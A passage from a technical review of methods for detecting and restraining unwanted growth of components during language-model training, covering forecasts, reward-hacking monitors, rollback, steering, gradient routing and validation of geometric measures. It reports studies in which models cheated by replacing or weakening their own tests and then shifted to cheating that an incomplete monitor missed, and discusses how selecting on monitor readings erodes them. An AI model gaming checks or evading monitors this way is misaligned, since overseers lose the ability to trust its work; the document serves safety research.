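2. For each example and each direction, it estimates how much of the change in loss came from movement along that direction. To a first approximation, this is the slope of the example's loss in that direction times the distance the parameters moved. The method adds a correction for curvature.
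3. It adds up these changes over training to give one loss curve per example and direction.
4. Within each direction, it groups examples whose curves have similar shapes, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

Suppose an example's loss has slopes of −2 and 0.5 in two directions, and the parameters move by 0.1 and 0.2 along them. These movements change the loss by −0.2 and +0.1, so the plain loss falls by only 0.1, which hides the drop of 0.2 along the first direction.

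Kangaslahti and colleagues call a breakthrough hidden if it starts after the ordinary loss curve has flattened. They date its start by comparing the change over the next few checkpoints with the change over the previous few, so they can't date it until those later checkpoints exist. They also discard directions along which the loss didn't fall between the first checkpoint and the last. A developer partway through a run could choose directions using the checkpoints saved so far, but Kangaslahti and colleagues didn't test how well that works.

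### Whether the jump is in the model or the metric

Some abilities may seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score them. According to Barez and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many emergent abilities, meaning those that seem to appear abruptly as models improve, are artefacts of all-or-nothing metrics. If a model has the same independent chance of getting each token right in a ten-token answer, then raising that chance from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises the chance of a completely correct answer from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent to 60 per cent. A test that accepts only perfect answers would show almost no progress and then a sharp rise, even if the model's accuracy on each token improved steadily.

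A smoother behavioural metric might give the same warning as an internal signal, without the need to look inside the network. Yang reports a lead of 8,400 steps over test accuracy, for example, but the lead over a continuous measure of performance could be shorter.

The argument doesn't explain every jump. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still found abrupt emergence on two standard benchmarks when they scored the probability of the correct answer. Barez and colleagues cite other sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in internal representations, though they say it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. The recall circuit result is less vulnerable to the argument, because the plateau was in the loss, which is continuous.

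### Forecasts that already exist

The most developed forecasts of new abilities don't use internal signals. Snell and colleagues tried to predict when a language model would rise above chance on a task, using only models that were still at chance. They described performance by

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A is the rate of improvement, and E is the loss at which the ability emerges. Finetuning on examples of the task makes the ability emerge in weaker models, which means at a higher E. The more examples D they used, the further E moved:

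E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

They fitted k, α and C to finetuned models, then extrapolated back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives a forecast, which they call an emergence law, for the model without finetuning.

They fitted the law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four benchmarks. They then withheld the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked. For general-knowledge questions, it worked with models trained on 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The gap in compute was 3.9 times for maths word problems, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions. In a single run, where compute is proportional to the number of steps, a fourfold lead would mean that an ability that appears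 at step 100,000 could be forecast at step 25,000.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on models that already existed. Their one forecast beyond those models was that Llama 2 models would start to solve a difficult set of coding problems at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check it because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. The method also requires someone to name the behaviour and collect examples of it, and it doesn't identify the component responsible.

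Forecasts of reward hacking are closer to the concern about excess growth. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Abahana and colleagues, who compared successive checkpoints during training on human feedback. They counted a change as reward hacking if the model's reward stayed high while the quality of its answers, as human users would see it, fell. A predictor fitted to training diagnostics, including the reward model's uncertainty and the diversity of the outputs, forecast later reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.82. This result is useful, but as with the repetition loops, AUROC doesn't measure the lead time or the number of false alarms at a fixed threshold.

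Other monitors detect reward hacking without necessarily giving advance warning. *Predictable GRPO* (2026), a study of a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, compares how fast the reward rises on held-out tasks with how fast it rises on the training tasks. The ratio is about 1 in a healthy run and falls towards 0 as the model learns tricks that don't transfer. This shows when the two rewards separate, by which time the hacking has begun. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an index that flags extreme outliers in latent representations as early signs of hacking. It would need the same scoring against the onset of hacking before developers could rely on it as a warning.

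### How much training runs differ

A threshold from one run is useful only if the next run develops in a similar way. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the composition of the training batches. Accuracy began to improve at around step 1,000 at all sizes, and the models' internal representations of grammar and meaning followed similar trajectories.

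Individual answers were less consistent across runs. From about step 10,000, agreement between runs on multiple-choice questions was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two runs would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, they agreed on about 62 per cent. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were also clear outliers, with loss spikes and unusual accuracy, so a forecast based on a single earlier run could easily have relied on one of them.

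The consistency in timing is mostly good for forecasting, but it makes internal signals harder to test. If many abilities appear at around step 1,000 in every run, a signal that always changes at step 300 will precede them all, even if it is unrelated to them. A simple step counter would do equally well, so it is a baseline that an internal signal has to beat, like the rule that used only a response's length.

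### A test fixed in advance

Barez and colleagues say that early-warning signals need prospective validation before anyone can consider them reliable. A convincing test would have researchers register the signal, its threshold and the predicted behaviour before the run begins, along with the behavioural test that defines the onset. They could go about it as follows:

1. Use earlier runs to choose the signal, and set the threshold so that no more than, say, 5 per cent of runs without the behaviour raise an alarm.
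2. Train new models with several random seeds, on some data expected to produce the behaviour and on matched data expected not to.
3. Compute the signal as each checkpoint arrives, using only that checkpoint and earlier ones, and keep the behavioural results from whoever runs the monitor.
4. Report the share of runs with the behaviour that raised an alarm in time, the median lead time and the number of false alarms. Compare these with a step counter, random alarms and a continuous behavioural metric.

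A signal tested on only a few runs can look useful by chance. Suppose that 20 models develop the behaviour and a step counter would warn in time for half of them. A signal no better than the counter would have about a 2 per cent chance of warning in time for 15 or more, so 15 successes would be fairly good evidence that the signal improves on the counter. With only four runs, a signal no better than the counter would still warn in time for all four about 6 per cent of the time.

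The acceptable error rate depends on the consequences of a mistake. Barez and colleagues describe earlier work on forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular passage, in which researchers argued that missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm. A miss means training a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm only means discarding a cheap trial run. False alarms would matter more if each one interrupted an expensive run.

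Researchers would also have to let the runs continue after the alarm. If they stopped training whenever the signal crossed its threshold, they would never find out whether the behaviour would have appeared, so they couldn't tell a false alarm from a successful warning. Small models suit this test because letting an unwanted behaviour develop in them does little harm.

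## Which signals should raise an alarm, and how to respond

Researchers have to decide what counts as a warning before they can test a warning signal on new runs. A component's rising influence is the simplest candidate, but on its own it would set off far too many alarms.

Suppose developers measure 10,000 components at each of 200 checkpoints, which gives 2 million readings. If chance variation pushes 0.1 per cent of the readings past the alarm threshold, the run produces about 2,000 false alarms, or ten per checkpoint, which would make an alarm from a dangerous component hard to pick out.

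Developers could wait for an alarm to repeat. If the readings varied independently, a harmless component would pass the threshold at three given checkpoints in a row only once in a billion times, so nearly all false alarms caused by noise would disappear. Waiting would not filter out components that grow because they are useful, or harmless oddities such as attention sinks, because these also stay above the threshold for many checkpoints. A better signal would depend on why a component is growing.

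### Influence on unrelated inputs

A component that affects answers on many unrelated subjects may be more worrying than one that affects only arithmetic. Developers could, for example, ablate it on 50 kinds of text and count how many kinds have more than 2 per cent of their answers change. If that count rose from 3 to 30 during training, the component's influence would have spread.

The closest evidence is the "toxic persona" feature behind emergent misalignment, whose effects spread from one subject to many. Researchers discovered this spread by testing the models' behaviour, and nobody seems to have tried using a count like this one as an alarm.

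The main difficulty is that useful components often have broad influence too. An induction head helps with code, recipes and court records because they all contain repetition. The count can also rise when the component hasn't changed, for instance because a backup for it has disappeared. Spreading influence is therefore a reason to examine a component, but weak evidence that anything is wrong with it.

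### Growth beyond usefulness

A component that keeps growing after it stops helping with the intended task is a more direct sign of excess growth. One could check for this by weakening the component slightly and seeing what gets worse, though no source has tested this.

In the example of the assistant that agrees with its users, agreement is most helpful at a strength of 0.4, but ratings are highest at a strength of 1. Suppose that answer quality falls with the squared distance from 0.4, and the reward with the squared distance from 1. At a strength of 0.2, turning agreement down by 10 per cent lowers both quality and reward. At 0.7, it lowers the reward but improves the answers. Developers should look for cases like this second one, where reward and quality move in opposite directions. To find them, they would need a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward's flaws, such as a few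 hundred answers that experts have checked.

A component can keep growing for benign reasons after further growth seems useful. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, finetuned GPT-2 Small for up to 100 epochs on sentences that end with one of two names. After one epoch, the right name's score was on average 6.32 higher than the wrong one's, a gap that makes the right name about 550 times as probable. By epoch 100 the gap was 26.83. The extra confidence was hardly necessary for choosing the right name, but it still lowered the loss, and the heads responsible kept growing.

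Heads that lower the right name's score also grew. The check I just described could flag them, because turning them down would help on this task. But these copy-suppression heads also contribute to self-repair, and Chhabra and colleagues suggest that this may be why training keeps them. A component that seems to work against a task may be doing something useful that the test doesn't cover.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that unwanted changes can come after most of the useful learning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finetuned models on insecure code and tested them every five steps. In the runs that became misaligned, on average 93 per cent of the learning on the coding task came before the first misaligned behaviour. These tests compared whole models, so they don't show that any particular component kept growing.

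### Fading rivals

A component may also be crowding out other circuits that could do the same job. To detect this, developers would ablate the competing circuits separately and together at each checkpoint.

There is good evidence that circuits replace one another, but the known cases are harmless. In grokking, the circuit that memorised the training examples fades, as developers would want. A circuit can also grow without displacing another. When Chhabra and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 Small, a head that had served as a backup began doing the same job as the main heads, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

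The weakening of one circuit as another grows is more alarming if the weakening circuit did the intended task better. For example, if an assistant's fact-checking circuit weakened as its tendency to agree with users grew, developers would have a reason to intervene even if the assistant's average rating were still improving.

### Movement along a power-seeking direction

Developers could also track how much each component moves the model along a power-seeking direction. The evidence for this signal is weak, because power-seeking contributed the least on average of the seven traits in the monitor for emergent misalignment.

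Finetuning on innocent text, such as text about election strategy, chess or company takeovers, might move the activations in the same direction without giving the model any tendency to seek power. A component's contribution would be stronger evidence of that tendency if it kept rising on neutral prompts and for several differently worded versions of the direction. No source has tested that combination on individual components.

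### Combining signals

If two signals each give false positives on 0.1 per cent of readings, and do so independently, both will give one on the same reading about once in a million. Requiring both signals before raising an alarm would then reduce the false alarms in two million readings from about 2,000 to about two. In practice the signals wouldn't be independent, because an induction head that becomes useful everywhere could trigger both by spreading its influence and displacing older circuits.

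Combining signals that have different innocent explanations makes more sense. One proposal, also untested, is to flag a component only if its influence keeps spreading to new kinds of text and the intended task doesn't suffer when the component is turned down. A useful induction head would meet the first condition but not the second.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, combined growth with a test of cause and effect. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a copy that had become misaligned through finetuning, and selected features from a sparse autoencoder in three stages:

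1. They ran both models on 44 general prompts and picked the features whose average activation had risen or fallen most.
2. They steered the original model along each feature to see whether it became misaligned, then steered the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether it recovered. They kept features that worked consistently in both directions.
3. They tried different steering strengths and ranked the features by the largest effect they could produce while keeping incoherent answers below a set limit.

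The second stage filters out features that merely changed at the same time as the behaviour. But the method relied on comparison with a finished misaligned model, so it is better for listing features to watch for in later runs than for catching an unknown feature the first time.

### Forked runs

Steering shows what a component can do at one checkpoint, but not why it grew. Researchers could investigate that with forked runs, which continue training from the same checkpoint with one difference between them:

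1. Make three copies of a checkpoint. Leave one intact, remove the suspect component from the second, and remove a randomly chosen component of the same kind from the third.
2. Continue training all three on the same data in the same order. Repeat this with several random seeds.
3. Compare how far the component grows back, the final loss, and the models' behaviour, especially on inputs where the training reward and the intended task disagree.

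How researchers remove the component can decide the result. If they set both weights of a two-weight path to zero, neither can change and the path never regrows, even if training would favour it. If they set only one to zero, the other is still in place and the path regrows quickly. Resetting the component to small random values, or to its values at an earlier checkpoint, is a fairer test.

Regrowth is common in harmless components. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) finetuned small language models to pick out names of people, places and organisations. They then removed the half of each model's neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. DistilBERT's F1 score on the task fell from 0.937 to 0.034, and two epochs of retraining brought it back to 0.915. The concept reappeared partly in earlier layers and in neurons that had previously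 responded to similar concepts, so researchers have to look for regrowth outside the original location.

Lo and colleagues also removed random neurons from another model, DistilGPT2. Its F1 score fell from 0.443 to 0.219, recovered to 0.330 after two epochs, and slightly exceeded its original value after eight. Without a random control like this, researchers could mistake a network's general ability to recover for a special property of the suspect component.

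Healthy circuits regrow too. Chhabra and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 Small on sentences with the wrong final name until its name-copying heads stopped working. The original mechanisms returned after a few epochs of finetuning on correct sentences.

Regrowth therefore shows only that training favours the component on the current data. It is also mild evidence against self-reinforcement, because the component grew back without the help of its earlier strength. In the earlier example, two paths with three multiplied weights each start at strengths of 0.02 and 0.01 and finish at 0.88 and 0.12. If researchers cut the first path to 0.005 at the fork, it finishes at about 0.09 and the other at 0.91. The final loss is the same, but the first path ends up weaker than the second because it lost its lead.

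| Result of removing the component | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It returns, and the final loss is unchanged | Training favours it, whether or not it is harmful |
| It doesn't return, and the final loss is unchanged | Its earlier lead kept it in place, and something else can do the job |
| It doesn't return, and the final loss is higher | It helped with the training objective and is hard to relearn |
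| The model does the intended task at least as well and misbehaves less | The component's growth was probably excessive |

Only the last result suggests harm, and it can occur alongside any of the others. It would be more convincing if removing a random component had no such effect, and if the intact model earned a higher reward, since that would show what was reinforcing the unwanted behaviour. If the component regrows, the copies may end up behaving alike, so researchers would also need a copy in which it stays switched off throughout.

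Several seeds are necessary because two runs can differ by chance. Even if removal made no difference, the intact copy would misbehave more in all five pairs about 3 per cent of the time. Nobody seems to have published the full test for a component suspected of excess growth.

### From an alarm to a response

Barez and colleagues describe a general loop for intervening in a training run:

1. *Monitor* a chosen quantity at each checkpoint.
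2. *Define* its acceptable range in advance, along with the response if it leaves that range.
3. *Intervene* when that happens, for example by changing the data or returning to an earlier checkpoint.
4. *Re-evaluate* the model to check that the intervention worked and that the problem doesn't return during further training.

For the assistant, developers might decide beforehand to stop and run a forked test if agreement changes more than 5 per cent of a set of expert-checked answers. Deciding early matters because developers may be tempted to find a reason to raise the limit once a run has become expensive. The last step matters because components regrow.

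Barez and colleagues found no published system that carries out the whole loop at scale. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, and work on persona vectors comes closest to covering all of them, though only for finetuning.

### Rollback

The simplest response is to go back to a checkpoint from before the alarm. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, this would have avoided 71 per cent of the cases of emergent misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. In the other 29 per cent, no safe checkpoint kept that much of the learning.

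Those runs could stop early. If developers need to continue training, rolling back only gives them another chance to avoid the component, because the same data will probably strengthen it again. Resuming with a different random seed might be enough if the component became dominant because of a chance early lead, which is another reason to find out whether it regrows. Otherwise, they have to change something about the training.

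### Changing the data

If raters have rewarded agreement with mistaken users, developers can correct those ratings, remove the examples or give them less weight. But removing data can have side effects. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which deleting some people's personal information made a model memorise more of the information that remained. Developers therefore need to test whether the model has stopped learning from the removed data and what it learns from the rest.

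It is often unclear which examples strengthen a component. Patterning tries to calculate this from susceptibilities, which estimate how internal quantities would respond to a small change in the data:

dμ = χ dh

Here dh is the change in the weight given to each kind of data, χ contains the susceptibilities, and dμ is the resulting change inside the network. To choose the data, researchers run the calculation backwards:

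dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that should have the desired effect. Suppose one internal quantity has susceptibilities of 3 and 4 to two kinds of text, and researchers want to lower it by 1. The answer is to change their weights by −0.12 and −0.16, since 3 × (−0.12) + 4 × (−0.16) = −1.

*Patterning* tested this on the induction circuit in a language model with 3 million parameters. It identified the tokens most closely linked to the circuit, then trained new models with different weights on those tokens, using four seeds for each weight. A weight of zero almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Doubling or quadrupling the weight made them form sooner. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head, sometimes two, while those with quadruple weights often had three.

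They also used patterning to choose between two algorithms that small transformers could use to judge whether brackets were correctly nested. One algorithm checks the nesting, and the other only checks whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Both gave the right answer on every training sequence. The researchers told them apart with sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket but incorrect nesting.

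In one experiment, they added sequences that were almost correctly nested, which they expected to make the nesting algorithm more complex and therefore less likely. All 100 models learned to count instead. In another, they added sequences with almost equal numbers to discourage counting. Average accuracy on the test sequences rose from 0.31 to 0.50, as they had hoped. They had predicted that the extra data would make counting more complex, but it made checking the nesting simpler instead.

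That second result is a reason not to rely on the calculation alone. The equation assumes very small changes in the data, but the actual changes were large. Both experiments also changed the data from the start of training, so they don't show that patterning can restrain a component that has already grown.

Changing the order of the data can have a lasting effect in larger models. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) began training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with examples that help form a circuit for retrieving earlier text. This order covered only the first 1.2 billion of 100 billion tokens. After 82 billion tokens, the model matched the final performance of a model trained in the usual order, and it kept its advantage to the end. But the researchers were encouraging a useful circuit, and slowing an unwanted one may be harder.

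### Preventative steering and blocking

In preventative steering, developers add the direction for an unwanted trait, such as flattery, to the model's activations during finetuning and remove it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that with the vector added, the model no longer has to move in that direction itself to fit the data.

A simple equation shows the idea. Let s be the level of the trait that the data favour, a the level the weights produce, and c the level the added vector supplies:

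loss = ½(s − a − c)²

Training moves a towards s − c. If s and c are both 1, the weights have nothing to learn, and the trait stays at zero when developers remove the vector. If s is still 1 but c is 0.6, the weights learn 0.4. If c is 1.5, they learn −0.5, so the finished model has less of the trait than it started with.

A real trait is unlikely to lie so neatly along one direction. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that preventative steering reduced reward hacking in an 8-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it.

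Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead penalised the growth of the features they had selected. For features that rise with misalignment, they used

total loss = finetuning loss + λ Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

where zₖ is feature k's activation, zₖ⁰ is its activation in the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless the feature rises above its original level. (They reversed the sign for features that fall with misalignment.)

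The penalty was applied while finetuning models to give deliberately bad advice, and was meant to keep them from becoming generally misaligned. At one setting, it cut general misalignment by 93 per cent on average across six subjects. Incoherent answers increased by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4 per cent.

Misalignment returned when finetuning continued long enough, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that the model was producing it through other features or layers. This is probably a basic weakness of blocking. Unlike preventative steering, blocking doesn't reduce the error that drives the trait's growth, so training can still reduce that error by strengthening a component the penalty doesn't cover.

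### Gradient routing

Instead of preventing unwanted learning, developers can direct it to a part of the network they intend to delete. In gradient routing, they choose which parameters each training example may update. In its simplest form, the update to part P from example i is

−η × mᵢₚ × (gradient for P on example i)

where mᵢₚ is 1 if the example may update that part and 0 if it may not. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used a version with three steps. They added new neurons to a model, directed the updates from unwanted text mainly to those neurons, and deleted them after training.

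Developers could filter out the unwanted text instead, if they could find all of it. The advantage of routing is what Cloud and colleagues call absorption, in which the chosen part also takes over related material that nobody labelled. In one experiment, they directed updates for the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. The words most strongly associated with that dimension then included "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Los", none of which they had routed.

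Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured this more carefully in models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled and deleted the reserved part after training, a 64-million-parameter model did about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, more than 99 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had gone into the part they deleted.

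To explain this, Shilov and colleagues examined the gradients in a trained model without routing. Spanish text produced much stronger updates in the reserved part than English text did. Once that part handled Spanish, new Spanish examples mainly strengthened it further, which they call self-reinforcing localisation. This example is benign and deliberate, but it is some of the most direct evidence that a component's existing role can attract further learning in a language model.

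Shilov and colleagues also removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters. Relearning it took 350 finetuning steps, compared with 50 for a method that suppresses knowledge after training. Routing reduced training efficiency by about 5 or 6 per cent. They describe these small-scale results as a proof of concept.

Ward and colleagues extended gradient routing to reinforcement learning. Their 8-billion-parameter model had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code, but it also wrote the test that checked its solution. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, removing a rule from the test, or changing the puzzle. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

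They added two sets of neurons, one to keep and one to delete. Responses the monitor flagged updated only the set to be deleted, and all other responses updated both. They also trained the part they would keep on separate coding problems that offered no way to cheat. Before deletion, the model cheated with trivial tests in up to 38 per cent of its responses. After deletion, cheating of every kind was close to zero. On a version of the puzzles where it couldn't cheat, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before training.

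Gradient routing requires developers to set aside part of the network and label some examples of the unwanted behaviour before it develops, so it can't confine a component that nobody anticipated. But after an alarm, developers could return to an earlier checkpoint and route the examples that seemed to cause the component's growth. No source has tested this proposal either.

### When a signal stops working

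Responding to a signal can make it less reliable. When Ward and colleagues used the same incomplete monitor to lower the reward for cheating, the model stopped replacing tests. It learned to remove the rule instead, in about 26 per cent of its responses, and the monitor detected none of this cheating.

The same thing can happen when the signal isn't part of the reward. Suppose developers have 1,000 candidate models, 100 of which contain a harmful component, and a monitor that detects 90 of those. After they discard the models it flags, the ten harmful models it missed remain, and running it again won't find them. If developers build the next generation from the remaining models, and whatever made the ten hard to detect carries over, the monitor will detect far fewer than 90 per cent of the harmful models in that generation.

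A quiet reading can mean either that no harmful component has grown or that one has grown and the monitor can't detect it. Repeatedly selecting for quiet readings favours both. Choosing checkpoints, datasets or training settings by their readings has this effect even if developers never train on the signal directly. The model doesn't need to know about the monitor or plan anything for this to happen.

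Some responses create less of this pressure than others. When Ward and colleagues used the monitor for routing, it determined which parameters to update but didn't change the reward, so training created no particular incentive for cheating that the monitor missed. Comparing many routed models and keeping the one with the lowest monitor readings would have brought back some of the pressure.

Developers can also hold some signals back for audit, measuring them but not using them to choose data, settings or checkpoints. If a held-back signal detected 60 per cent of harmful models, and its misses were independent of the first monitor's, it would find about six of the remaining ten. It would probably find fewer if both signals used the same trait direction or test prompts. Each time developers change the training because of an audit, they select on that signal too, so they can reuse it only a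 limited number of times before they need a new one.

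## Whether the monitoring can be done at frontier scale

Developers of a frontier model would already have to measure thousands of components at many checkpoints, and holding signals back for audit adds more measurements. Whether they could do all this depends on whether the measurements stay valid in a large network, how much compute they take, and who has the checkpoints. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, reading a trait direction takes almost no compute at any model size, but the reading can still be wrong.

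### Testing geometry against a known circuit

Geometric measurements such as the LLC are especially hard to validate because nobody knows their true values for a large transformer or which of its components should score highly. Ji and colleagues therefore first identified a circuit in Pythia's one-billion-parameter model using ablations and similar interventions rather than geometry. They then measured the geometry of all 144 attention heads and MLPs at all 154 checkpoints and compared the results with that circuit.

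The circuit closes brackets. Given a string such as "( [ ]", the model has to predict the bracket that closes the most recent one still open. A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping a list of open brackets, so the researchers knew the correct value of every intermediate quantity. They assigned 26 components to five stages:

1. The MLP and all eight heads in the first layer identify the current bracket.
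2. Five MLPs and three heads in the next five layers update a record of the brackets that are still open.
3. Five later heads read from this record which type of bracket has to close next.
4. One MLP converts that type into a closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs adjust the final prediction.

To check the second stage, they took the outputs of the components that write the record and removed the 24 directions that hold it. Accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing 24 random directions left it between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent. The model's accuracy was only moderate before the removal, mainly because it often predicts another opening bracket, which is usually allowed too.

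The researchers then compared each component's ablation effect with three geometric measures. All of them depend on curvature, which here means how sharply the model's predictions change as the component's weights move in some direction:

- The *Fisher trace* adds up the curvature over all directions, and shows how much a small random change to the weights disturbs the predictions.
- The *count of constrained directions* is roughly half the number of directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold, however far above it they are. Close to the trained weights, it is practically the same as the LLC estimate.
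- The *gain* measures how quickly the predictions change when the component's whole output becomes slightly stronger or weaker.

If μᵢ is the curvature in direction i, the first two are

Fisher trace = ½ Σ μᵢ

count = ½ Σ Tμᵢ / (1 + Tμᵢ)

where a larger T lets weaker curvatures count. In the main comparison T was one million.

To be useful for monitoring, a measure should rise and fall with a component's influence. The table gives the median rank correlation between changes in the two from one checkpoint to the next. A value of 1 would mean that larger changes in one always went with larger changes in the other, and 0 that they were unrelated. The researchers first adjusted for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. For the count and the gain, they also adjusted for the Fisher trace.

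| Measure | All 144 components | The 26 circuit components | All components, each compared with the typical component's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Gain | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The last column shows that a head's Fisher trace followed the influence of the typical component almost as well as it followed the head's own influence, so most of the correlation reflects a trend across the whole model. Some of it was specific to the component, since the traces of 82 per cent of components matched their own component's influence better than they typically matched another's. But an alarm based on the trace would tend to go off for much of the network at once.

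The count, by contrast, was specific to each component but barely tracked the growth of components in the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew stronger along already constrained directions, which doesn't add to the count.

Suppose three directions in a component's weights each have a curvature of 0.01, and the component's effect on the output then doubles. Curvature scales with the square of the effect, so each curvature rises to 0.04. The Fisher trace quadruples from 0.015 to 0.06, but the count barely changes, from 1.49985 to 1.49996.

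A component that grows beyond its use has usually formed already, and the count works worst for components that have already formed. The two-weight path showed that, in theory, a component can grow without raising the LLC. The bracket circuit is evidence that this also happens in a real language model, although its growth was presumably useful.

The gain did best, as expected, since turning a component's output down to zero is ablation and turning it down slightly is a mild form of it. The gain also doesn't require researchers to choose what to put in the component's place. However, it followed ablation less closely in the circuit than elsewhere, so a small change to an important component doesn't fully predict what happens when the component is removed.

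### Growth that comes from other parts of the network

The Fisher trace of every component fell during training, typically by a factor of 9.4, and rose again late in the run. To find out why, Ji and colleagues built hybrid networks from pairs of checkpoints. They divided the weights into the component's own, those in earlier layers, and the rest (mostly in later layers). They took each group from either the earlier or the later checkpoint and averaged over the eight possible combinations to find each group's share of the change in the trace.

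Changes in earlier layers accounted for essentially all of the late rise, with a median share of 108 per cent. The median share for the component's own weights was −23 per cent, so changes in those weights alone would have lowered the trace. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from a head's rising trace that the head was strengthening itself.

Developers could use the same technique on ablation effects to find out whether a suspect component has changed or only the network around it has. They would need to interpret the results carefully, because a network assembled from two checkpoints has mismatched parts. In this study, mixing checkpoints 6,000 steps apart changed the loss by up to 0.2.

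Measuring components one at a time can also miss redundancy among them. Removing all eight first-layer heads together did far more damage than the sum of removing each alone, because when one is removed, others can compensate. The sum of the heads' Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of their separate ablation effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight.

Testing groups directly soon becomes impractical. The 144 components form 10,296 pairs, and 10,000 components would form about 50 million. Ji and colleagues tested 86 pairs and found that a geometric measure of interaction correlated only weakly with the extra damage from removing both members of a pair, at about 0.15 in the circuit and 0.05 elsewhere. These correlations are too weak for developers to use in choosing which of 50 million pairs to examine.

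### When the sampler leaves the trained model behind

LLC estimates come from randomly perturbed copies of the network, so they describe the trained model only if those copies still behave much like it. Ji and colleagues found that copies of the one-billion-parameter model often did not.

In one set of runs at the final checkpoint, the trained model's loss on closing brackets was 1.38, while the disturbed networks averaged 10.56. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so the disturbed networks had lost nearly all of the model's ability to predict closing brackets.

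An estimate from such networks can still look sensible. If the loss after disturbance is always about 10, the estimate is roughly proportional to 10 minus the ordinary loss, so it rises through training because the model improves. The whole-model estimates in these runs had a correlation of about −0.99 with the ordinary loss. The correlation was much weaker after step 2,000, so the model's improvement explains the early rise better than the later changes.

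They also tried the settings of the standard software for these estimates. The sampler still moved typical weights by about three times their size or more, and no run ended in the region where the model's predictions stayed roughly the same. Depending on the settings, 21 to 24 of the 24 estimates were negative, which a true LLC can't be. When they pulled the weights back hard enough to keep the predictions intact, the loss no longer mattered, and the estimates reflected only the strength of the pull.

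To solve this, they sampled small random changes to the weights and discarded any that altered the predictions by more than a fixed amount. This worked well very close to the trained model, but there the estimate depended almost entirely on curvature, which other methods can measure without this kind of sampling.

The failure doesn't necessarily extend to all other work in this area. Urdshals and colleagues and Gordon and colleagues used a version of the sampler that Ji and colleagues did not test, which adapts its step size to each weight. It would still be sensible for any study of a larger model to include the same check of how well the disturbed networks predict text.

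### From brackets to ordinary text and larger models

On the artificial bracket strings, the LLC estimate and the ablation effect ranked the 144 components fairly similarly at the final checkpoint, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was slightly negative. The natural sample was small, with 177 closing brackets compared with 5,493 in the artificial one, and the researchers had not identified the circuit on natural text.

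The results also depended heavily on how the disturbances were scaled. In the main comparison, Ji and colleagues scaled each disturbance to the typical size of the weights it affected. When they instead disturbed all weights by the same absolute amount, which also changed the overall size of the disturbance, the correlations rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. It isn't obvious which scaling is right for a model whose circuits are unknown, and the choice could affect which components look important.

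For whole models, the main evidence is the compression study, which went up to 6.9 billion parameters. Urdshals and colleagues found a very close linear relationship between the estimated LLC and the precision a model needs over the checkpoints included in the fit (R² = 0.98). But both quantities increase during training, and any two steadily rising curves will fit each other fairly well. The researchers say the estimate's main limitations are its sensitivity to its settings and a likely gap between estimated and true values.

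The largest model Ji and colleagues mention in this line of work is a 9-billion-parameter reward model, studied in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning, and this one is a sensible target because flaws in the reward can cause excess growth. But Ji and colleagues point out that work at these sizes had no independently identified mechanism to check the geometry against.

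This will probably remain a problem in frontier models. Bracket matching has a known algorithm with exact intermediate values, but a tendency to flatter users has neither. Researchers could plant a known circuit in a large model and see which measurements detect it, but a planted circuit may be easier to find than one that forms on its own during training.

### What susceptibilities cost

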